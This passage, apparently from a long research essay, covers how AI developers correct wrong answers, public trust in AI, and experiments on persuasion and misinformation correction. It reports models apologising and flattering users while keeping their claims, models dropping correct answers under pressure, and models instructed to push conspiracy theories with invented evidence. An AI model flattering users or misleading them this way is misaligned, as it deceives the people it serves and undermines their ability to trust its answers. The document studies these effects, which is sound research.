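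When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. It doesn't want a model to decide which instructions are good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Mowshowitz reports that, under the October version of the Spec, a model should raise any disagreement with decisions made about it but still support people's efforts to correct it or shut it down.

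Anthropic is blunter that its rules may be wrong. It expects parts of the constitution to look misguided in hindsight, perhaps deeply so, and it wants Claude to challenge the company and refuse its requests if they are seriously unethical. Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's reliance on rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character. The difference matters little in practice to someone who thinks a model is wrong about a contested question, because either company may listen to the objection but neither company's document obliges it to change anything.

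Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Members of the public can send comments, and OpenAI says their comments have led to many changes. It also argues that a public rule helps people tell whether an odd answer is a mistake or a policy. This is an advantage over an expert who avoids a subject for reasons nobody knows.

The rules still let other businesses that build on the model make it take a side. In one example in the 2025 Spec, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it is supposed to answer no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.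 That promise would rule out something like Grok's South African instruction, but not an instruction that compromised objectivity by accident. Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping the promise without seeing the messages.

### Courts, regulators and government buyers

Most people can only ask a company to change its model. Courts and governments can order the change or make refusing expensive, but the law mainly covers false statements about particular people.

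Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought one of the first defamation suits over a chatbot's answer. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any damage.

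On this reasoning, a general warning can protect a developer from having to answer for a particular error. A journal, by contrast, couldn't defend a false paper by printing a warning that some of its articles may be wrong.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement gave him some influence over how the model handles contested subjects, which people with different political views who hadn't sued didn't have.

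European data-protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this right in complaints about ChatGPT. A 2024 complaint concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but couldn't correct it. In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number of children. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

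These complaints show that a right designed for databases, where a clerk can change one field in a record, is hard to apply to a trained model.

Neither defamation law nor data protection law helps much with contested questions, because an error about whether minimum wages reduce employment, for example, doesn't defame anyone or misstate anyone's personal data.

Governments can use their purchasing to influence how models answer contested questions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". These meant that a model should prioritise accuracy, acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and not favour what the order called ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Under guidance issued that December, agencies had to write the principles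 into their contracts.

A large customer can get a developer's attention without proving that anyone suffered harm. But when the customer is a government, this is close to the capture that Evans and colleagues feared, because the government of the day decides what counts as neutral. Developers may also apply a government's preferences to everyone, to avoid maintaining two versions of a model.

Officials can put pressure on AI companies without buying anything from them. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Any such ranking is a matter of opinion, so if a company changes its model after such a demand, people will disagree about whether it corrected a bias or introduced one.

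Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a less political route, modelled on how security experts report software flaws. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, recommended standard forms for reporting a model's flaws, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre to pass reports to every developer affected. The centre matters because models from different companies share many errors, so a report to one company may be useful to all of them.

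Security flaws are easier to report than mistaken views. An engineer who receives a report of a leaked password can confirm it in an afternoon. If the report claims that the model underrates the evidence for a theory of ulcers, the engineer would need to ask a specialist, and another specialist might disagree. A researcher could more easily report that the model had described the question as settled, because showing that experts disagree is much simpler than showing who is right.

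### Nobody publishes an errata page

When a journal corrects an article, it names the article, states what was wrong and gives the right version. No major AI developer seems to publish anything comparable for its models' answers.

Developers do publish partial records. OpenAI has put successive versions of the Model Spec on GitHub, so anyone can see how its rules have changed, though OpenAI said in 2025 that it would no longer write a blog post about every update. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, and Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude app. Because these documents record only instructions, they can't show how the models' answers changed.

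Release notes don't serve as errata either. Releasebot lists 15 notices about OpenAI's models between March and November 2026, covering new models, retirements, prices, style and changes to the Spec. None identifies a claim that a model used to get wrong. The August entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions clearer rules for how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, but gives no examples of false premises that it had been accepting.

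Nobody has produced such a list, for good reasons. A model's position is a tendency across many wordings of a question, so a developer often can't state exactly what the model's earlier position was. A new version may change millions of answers, most of which nobody has examined. A company might also hesitate to publish a list of its errors because a plaintiff could use it to show negligence.

A developer could still keep a fixed set of questions and publish how each version of its model answers them. For the invented migraine advice, an entry might show that the March model recommended a raised pillow in 62% of answers and the June model in 8%, with a link to the trial that prompted the change. OpenAI already publishes something similar for its rules, a set of test scenarios and a chart of how well successive models comply with each part of the Spec. But a model can follow all of those rules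 while fairly and accurately summarizing experts who are wrong, so compliance doesn't show that its answers are correct.

For contested questions, the entries would have to record changes without always calling them corrections. An entry showing that a model had moved from opposing rent control to giving a neutral summary would be useful to a tenant, an economist or a journalist, whichever answer they preferred. It would also let critics ask the company why the answer had changed. At present, they can notice such a change only if someone saved the old answers.

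## How much authority people give AI answers

A model's wrong answers do harm when people believe them, so the amount of harm depends on how much people treat the model as an epistemic authority, meaning a source they rely on because they think it knows more than they do.

Researchers study how much authority people give AI answers by measuring trust, reliance and persuasion, which don't always occur together. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that raising his pillow will prevent migraines. He may tell a pollster that he doesn't trust chatbots, then raise the pillow anyway because it's easy to try. If the chatbot adds a convincing explanation about blood flow, he may come to believe the advice, as he might if he had read the same explanation in a magazine. Neither what he tells the pollster nor what he does with the pillow shows whether he is deferring to a machine or agreeing with an argument.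 To find out, an experimenter has to change either the text or its named source while keeping the other the same.

### What people tell pollsters

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. Simon (2026), who co-wrote it, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 51% of people in the six countries with earlier figures now use AI every week. The share was 18% in 2024 and 34% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

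Among people who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, and the figures were similar for advice (76%) and news (72%). But when Simon and his colleagues asked about the main reasons for using AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% chose getting more reliable information than elsewhere.

American polls on health show the same pattern. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Of those who had asked AI about their health in the past year, 65% said a major reason was wanting quick information or support. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information seemed as reliable as a health professional's, though another 47% called this a minor reason.

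Trust is much lower among people who don't use AI for these purposes:

| Question | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for reliable health information (KFF, United States) | 69% | 18% |
| The same, for mental health information (KFF, United States) | 62% | 16% |
| Trust news from AI chatbots (Reuters Institute, worldwide) | 44% | 17% |

This gap helps explain how use can grow quickly while the public's trust stays low. In KFF's poll, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health advice. With 69% of users and 18% of non-users trusting it for health information, about 33% of all adults did (0.29 × 69 + 0.71 × 18). If new users came to trust AI at the same rate as existing users, a ten-point rise in use would raise that figure by only about five points, and it wouldn't reach half until about 63% of adults were using AI for health. The real rise may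 be slower, because the people most inclined to trust AI probably started using it first. The polls also can't show whether trust leads people to use AI or using it leads them to trust it.

People also sometimes see AI answers they didn't ask for. In the nine-country survey, 57% of respondents said they had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine in the past week.

Reported trust also depends on the exact question. The 44% who trust news from chatbots and Simon's 72% both seem to describe people who get news this way, since the first survey's overall figure of 20% makes sense only if "users" are about a tenth of the public. The gap may exist partly because the two surveys covered different countries, but people may also think poorly of chatbots in general while trusting the answers they got themselves.

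People may use chatbots even if they distrust the companies that make them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites a CNN poll from June in which 69% trusted AI companies only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

For its June report, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 American adults how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false. For information from AI, 56% were very or somewhat confident, compared with 80% for information from a doctor or other health professional. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident about information from AI. That group had grown from 17% of adults in 2024 to 29%. Such confidence may be reasonable for questions with a known answer, but even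 specialists can't yet tell which claims about a disputed treatment are true.

Some polls also ask what people do after reading an AI answer, which comes closer to measuring reliance. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other health professional, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Some of the others may have correctly concluded that they didn't need to. The Reuters Institute found that 9% of people in 27 countries used chatbots for news, and a little under half of those users (4% of the total) always or often clicked through to the original source. All these figures are self-reported, and people may claim to check more often than they do.

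### Advice from a formula

Psychologists were studying how people respond to machine advice before chatbots existed, and two well-known papers seem to disagree. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate something, such as a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them some advice and let them revise the estimate. They measured reliance as the share of the distance that a person moved towards the advice:

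weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 170 and settles on 160 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. In the photograph experiment, people gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

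Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite tendency in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Participants had to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

Both results can be right, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail and many of Dietvorst's had. People may at first give a machine's advice extra weight, then judge it more harshly once they catch an error. If so, errors on contested questions are unusually unlikely to provoke this reaction, because users rarely find out the answer was wrong. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may lose more of a user's trust than one that has misjudged the effects of rent control for years.

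These algorithms gave only numbers. A chatbot also gives reasons, so people may change their minds because they find the reasons convincing rather than because an AI gave them.

### The same words under different names

Changing the label on a piece of advice has had quite different effects in different experiments.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people the same answers to medical questions, attributed to a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved.

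In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the messages came from an expert AI, told others that they came from a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views.

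In *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024), Artur Klingbeil and colleagues measured how much people relied on AI advice when making decisions for money in an experiment. Knowing that advice came from an AI made people follow it too readily, even when it contradicted their own judgement and other information they had.

So an AI label reduced trust, left persuasion about the same and increased reliance. No single figure for "trust in AI" could have predicted all three results. The topics also differed, so the type of measure may not explain all of the variation. People have long experience of doctors, for example, and may judge medical answers by a higher standard than advice in an unfamiliar game.

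People were more likely to check an answer themselves when the AI expressed uncertainty, according to earlier work cited by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that a plain tone changed beliefs most. In their experiment, people moved further towards the AI's position on factual claims (15.4 points on average) than on opinions (10.9). People who held their first view more strongly were less likely to switch sides.

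People sometimes resist an AI's answer because they misread it. In 19.3% of Wu and colleagues' trials, people moved away from the AI's position. That fell to 12.2% when the researchers measured movement against what each person thought the AI's position was, so misreading accounted for over a third of the apparent resistance.

### When an AI checks the news

Following an authority helps people only if the authority is right. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the AI's answers on factual claims were always correct, and reading them raised people's share of correct judgements from 63% to 80%.

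Matthew DeVerna and colleagues studied a less reliable checker in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). More than 2,000 people judged political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about most of the true ones and called some of them false.

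Overall, the AI's checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, while checks written by people did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it had labeled them uncertain. In another version of the experiment, people could choose whether to see the AI's checks, and those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines. They may have been more credulous to begin with, since the researchers didn't decide at random who saw the checks.

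The model dates from 2023, and current models would label these headlines much more accurately. But the effect of its uncertainty still matters for contested questions, where "unsure" is often the honest answer. Some readers apparently took "unsure" to mean that a headline they would otherwise have doubted might be true. A model would probably do better to explain what is uncertain and why, though DeVerna and colleagues didn't test that.

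### Removing one feature at a time

Conversations with AI can weaken conspiracy beliefs that other corrections barely affect. One possible explanation is that people defer to a machine because they see it as neutral and well informed. Costello, Pennycook and David Rand tested this and several other explanations in *Just the Facts*, published in November 2026.

Two experiments included 2,193 American adults in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model condensed this into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The average rating was about 81. The participant then discussed the theory with a model that argued against it, and rated the statement again. In other versions, the experimenters changed one feature at a time to see whether the effect would disappear.

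| Experiment | What the experimenters changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 10.9 |
| 1 | The model tried to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| 1 | The model's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants knew that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Participants saw the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | The statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
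| 1 | Participants rated the statement before listing their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | The model used no facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| 2 | Nothing | 14.6 |
| 2 | The model sent one message instead of having a conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | The conversation was about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that sharply weakened the effect. The model still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Of the participants who had leaned towards believing their theory, 5.7% ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation. This suggests that people weren't simply deferring to the AI, since its verdict was the same in both versions. But the version without facts may also have done badly because people disliked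 emotional appeals from a machine.

The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, so friendly back-and-forth contributes fairly little. The friendliness of the model's first reply also had no clear link with how much people changed their minds. People changed their minds more when the model used more facts and reasoning, and when it cited more sources and experts. When asked what had persuaded them, they mostly mentioned facts and logic, and few mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

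Several of the other features may still matter somewhat, because the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. For example, the effect dropped from 10.9 to 9.1 points when people knew that the model was meant to change their minds. Knowing this might have made them a little harder to persuade, but the difference could also be chance.

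Trust in AI made some difference too. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Costello and Pennycook combined their second experiment with two from 2024, giving 2,594 people. People with fairly low trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than those who had discussed something unrelated, and this effect was about 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust. If that trend held across the whole scale, the effect would be almost 13 points larger for someone who strongly agreed than for someone who strongly disagreed. However, people who trust AI may also differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade.

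### Would a human expert have done as well?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues tested more directly whether the perceived source matters. Each of the 955 participants held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief, and all of them talked to a model that argued against it. The experimenters told some participants that the model was an AI and others that it was a human expert, and they also varied whether it wrote in a humanlike tone. Belief fell in every group, and neither the label nor the tone significantly changed how much it fell.

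Together with *Just the Facts*, this is good evidence against the idea that AI persuades people mainly because it is a machine. It also suggests that a human with the same evidence could be about as persuasive, though few people could produce that evidence on demand for any theory a stranger names.

But the facts persuaded people only because people believed them. In *Just the Facts*, for example, the model said that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the steel in a building had reached up to 1,000°C. A participant who hadn't read the institute's report had to take the model's word for it. People probably do the same with a human expert, so ordinary deference to anyone who seems well informed could explain much of the persuasion in these experiments.

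Persuasion by facts is less reassuring than it sounds. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a model argue in favour of conspiracy theories, participants came to believe them more, even though many of the model's supporting claims were false. On a contested question, a model could persuade people without false claims, because both sides have real evidence it could select from.

The participants in *Just the Facts* also had their own views and reasons to weigh against the model's. A person looking up an unfamiliar medicine has no such view and may accept a one-line answer without any evidence, so deference to AI could easily be stronger in such cases. That deference could still be rational in Lange's sense if the system is reliable, but none of these experiments tested whether people defer more to reliable systems than to unreliable ones.

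### What models do when users object

When a user questions an answer, the model's reply affects whether they keep treating the model as an authority. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied these replies in 14 models. They wrote 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, divided equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice.

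After the model answered, the researchers sent a scripted objection. Some objections disputed the answer itself ("That's completely false"), its evidence, the model's competence or its agreement with established knowledge. For advice, others questioned the model's right to give it or warned that it could cause harm. Each objection came in mild, medium and strong versions. This produced 2,310 different exchanges for each model, or 32,340 replies in total. Another model sorted the replies by what happened to the original claim:

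| What the model did with its original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept it | 65.0% |
| Softened or modified it | 18.4% |
| Dropped it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with a different claim | 1.5% |

In 85% of replies, the model validated the user by apologising, praising the objection or agreeing with part of it. It openly resisted in only 2.3%. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, but the model kept its claim in 59% of those, compared with 68% of replies without one. It apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild objections and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may therefore think that the model has corrected itself when it has kept its original claim.

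Models differed widely in how often they dropped their original claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%, but more capable models weren't consistently firmer. When a user disputed a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than usual, while the small DeepSeek model kept its claim 25 points less often. These models are now somewhat outdated, and the small ones were already old when the study appeared.

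Models sometimes referred users to another authority, usually a professional. They did this in 57% of replies about health advice, 49% about legal advice, and only about 14% about political advice. Politics has no profession that people can turn to as patients turn to doctors. So on many contested questions, a model has no obvious person to refer the user to, and a single expert might give them only one side of the dispute.

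### Firmness and yielding

These figures can't justify praising firm models for standing by the truth or blaming them for stubbornness. Alnasser and colleagues sent their objections whether or not the original answer was right, and about 96% of the answers to the factual questions were right. The objections also contained no new evidence. The best reply to "That's completely false" was therefore usually to keep the claim and explain why. It also isn't surprising that models replaced a claim only 1.5% of the time, since the user hadn't offered an alternative.

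Giving in easily to users' objections would have made the factual answers worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 96 right, and abandons a random 15% of its answers when a user objects. It would abandon about 14 right answers and, on average, less than one wrong one. Alnasser and colleagues cite an experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a user asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

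Perfect firmness has the opposite fault. A model that never changed its answers would keep all 96 right ones, but it would also keep the other four after a user had produced conclusive evidence against them. To count as correction, a change has to depend on the quality of the objection. One way to measure this is:

responsiveness = share of sound objections that change the answer − share of unsound objections that change it

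The score is the share of sound objections that change a model's answer minus the share of unsound objections that do. A model that never changes its answer scores zero, as does one that gives in to every objection. One that changes its answer after 80% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones scores 70 percentage points. Alnasser and colleagues' scripts can help estimate only the second share, because their objections gave no sound reason to change the answer. GPT-5.2's low rate of dropped claims could therefore mean that it judges evidence well or that it ignores users altogether.

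The same test would work on contested questions, because testers need only two objections of clearly different strength and don't have to know which side is right. When a model recommends sleeping with the head raised, one user could describe a careful trial with 4,000 patients that found no benefit, and another could describe one cousin's experience. The trial should change the model's answer more than the cousin's experience does. Testers should then repeat the test with evidence in favour of raised pillows, in case the model changes its answer more readily in one direction.

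Even a model that passed would normally change its answer only in that conversation, unless the developer learned of the objection and acted on it.

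## Whether false beliefs taken from AI survive correction

After a developer fixes a wrong answer and tells everyone who received it, some of them may still reason as if the old answer were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. They discovered it decades before chatbots, in experiments using false claims in made-up news reports. Those experiments give a baseline for judging whether false beliefs taken from AI are unusually hard to correct.

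### The warehouse fire

In the standard experiment, people read 10 to 15 short messages about an event, such as a fire in a warehouse. Early on, they read that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids there, and later that the liquids were never there. They then answer questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?", and the researchers count how often the answers mention the liquids. For comparison, some people never see the correction, and others never read about the liquids at all.

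A correction usually reduces how often people mention a false claim, but often not to the level of people who never read it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that this can happen even when readers demonstrably remember the correction. For example, someone may say, when asked, that there was no gas in the warehouse, and a minute later blame exploding gas for the smoke.

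Psychologists have two main explanations, which could both be right. One is that readers build a mental picture of the event in which the liquids explain the fire, and they don't fully remove the liquids because that would leave the fire without a cause. The other is that readers remember both messages, but the false one comes to mind more easily. A correction that supplies a different cause works better, which fits the first explanation, but the false message often still has some influence.

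False claims don't always continue to influence people after correction. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections undid the effect of favourable false claims but only part of the effect of unfavourable ones. The corrections removed about the same amount in both cases, but the unfavourable claims had changed attitudes more to begin with.

### Who makes the correction

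In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested how much the credibility of each source matters. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down after dead fish turned up in the water. One source said a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger.

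The accusation had more lasting influence when a journalist made it and less when a journalist corrected it, but only if readers knew the source before reading the statement. If they found out afterwards, the source's credibility made no difference.

If the same applies to AI, a false claim from a model someone regards as an authority will be harder to correct than one from a stranger. Telling the person later that the model is unreliable may not help much, because the claim already shapes how they understand the subject.

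Other experiments have found weaker effects of credibility. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, corrections from trustworthy sources worked no better than corrections from expert ones, perhaps because readers weren't paying attention to the source. It also may not matter much whether the corrector is a person or a machine. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (2024) found that people trusted an AI's corrections about equally whether they were labeled "human" or "AI", though the corrections worked slightly better with no label.

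Explaining how an error arose seems to add little to a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, told 365 Americans the warehouse fire story in a series of tweets. Some read only that the claim about the liquids was false, while others also read that it had been an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. Neither explanation made the correction more effective, and a second experiment gave the same result. So a developer probably gains little by telling users that its model "hallucinated" some advice, and would do better to tell them what to do instead.

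### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

Costello and colleagues tested whether people abandon false beliefs that an AI has just given them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its likelihood of being true between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated it again. In every experiment except the third, the model was allowed to invent evidence.

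| Experiment | Model | Average rise when it argued for the theory (points) | Average fall when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

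In the first experiment, the model was on average about as good at misleading people as at informing them, but very large changes in belief were more common when it argued against the theory. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of those conversations, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. People didn't seem to notice that the misleading model, which argued for the theory, was less reliable. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model arguing against it, and their trust in AI rose more.

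The instruction to be accurate worked partly by stopping the model from promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, the model often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect on belief.

After the misleading conversations, the researchers corrected what the model had said. Participants read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted each false claim. It had been given the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead.

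In the first experiment, the correction reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour began at 49, rose to 99 after the misleading conversation, and fell to 10 after the correction.

This is strong evidence that people can quickly give up false beliefs they got from an AI. It counts against the most pessimistic reading of Kidd and Birhane's prediction that such beliefs would be hard to update.

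But the false claims may still have had a lasting influence, even though people ended below their starting belief. In the first experiment, people whom the model had only argued out of a theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, about six points lower than those it had misled and then corrected. In the second experiment, the gap was almost ten points. These gaps could be the continued influence effect, or the corrective conversation may have been less persuasive because it rebutted particular claims instead of making a full case against the theory. Participants also rated the theory directly, whereas the warehouse questions test whether false claims still affect people's reasoning.

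People may be slower to pass on a false belief from an AI than to adopt it, which is another reason for optimism. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than nine points, which could have been chance. These results are about posting in public, which isn't the same as mentioning something to a friend.

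### A correction most users never get

The corrections in these experiments were unusually good. They came within minutes, made it plain that the AI had misled the person, and reached every misled participant. They were also based on exact knowledge of what the first model had said and of its instructions to mislead. Costello and colleagues don't report a later follow-up, so the false beliefs might have returned.

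Ordinary users seldom learn that an earlier answer was wrong, and a correction that does reach them may come months later. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises a 2019 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, which pooled 32 studies of the continued influence effect. Corrections worked less well when they came after a delay, when people had met the false claim several times, or when it had come from a credible source. All three could apply to a wrong answer from a chatbot that someone uses every day.

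An AI developer that stores conversations could search them for a wrong answer and notify the users who received it, though many people would object to the search. Facebook began sending similar notices in 2020 to people who had interacted with posts about COVID-19 that it later removed as harmful misinformation.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested who should deliver such a correction. Their 120 participants chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a correction came from Drew itself, a web page or a second bot called Dr. Kerry. Belief in the false claim fell by about the same amount in all three groups, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale.

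People who got the correction from Drew rated their trust in Drew afterwards at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 in the other groups. A company therefore has a commercial reason to let its model correct itself. Whether the added trust is good for users depends on the model, since they may also believe its next mistake. The experiment took about half an hour, so it did not test corrections that arrive weeks later.

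A correction notice helps only the people who read it, however persuasive it is. Suppose 18,000 people got bad migraine advice from a model, the company can still identify half of them, and 30% of those open the notice. If every reader drops the false belief, the notice corrects 2,700 people, or 15% of the total. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the correction reached every participant, so their results can't be applied directly to the public.

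Someone writing a correction notice on a contested question could honestly say that the model had invented a study, but not that one side's view was an error.

### Errors that outlast the AI's help

False memories caused by a chatbot can last at least a week after the conversation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. When a chatbot based on a language model asked the questions, about 36% of the misleading ones produced false memories, compared with 11% in a control group. A week later the chatbot group's rate was still about 37%, but the gap had narrowed because the control group's rate had risen to 20%.

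People can also learn an AI's systematic mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The rule was simple. For half the students, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of the 60 samples but was always wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells. Students who had its help got an average of 2.2 of those ten wrong, compared with 0.7 for students working alone.

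In a second experiment, the AI's advice stopped after 60 samples. People who had received it kept making the AI's mistakes on new samples, even though they knew the rule and could see the cells. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a similar effect with faces. After seeing a biased AI's answers, people became more biased when judging whether a group of faces looked mostly happy or sad.

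People copy fewer of an AI's mistakes when warned that it can be wrong, but they still copy some. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, people who heard the first copied fewer of the AI's mistakes. In a later experiment, people who used the AI after reading a general warning about AI errors still made more mistakes than people who had no AI help.

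AI may affect moral views in the same way. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on people's moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, though only about 50 people took part.

The experiments show how long these errors can last when nobody corrects them, so they don't show how well the errors would resist correction. The results also come from short laboratory tasks, and Spiro found no detectable influence of AI on experienced forecasters.

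### How long corrections from AI last

The effect of a correction may fade over time. The most encouraging result comes from experiments that Costello, Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. Conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

Corrections of ordinary myths have been less stable. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI tutor at first reduced belief in myths more than a textbook passage did. Two months later, both groups still did better than a control group, but the AI tutor's advantage over the textbook had shrunk.

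Political persuasion fades even faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested people again five to ten months after a conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, so about 15% of it remained. The effect of expert human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

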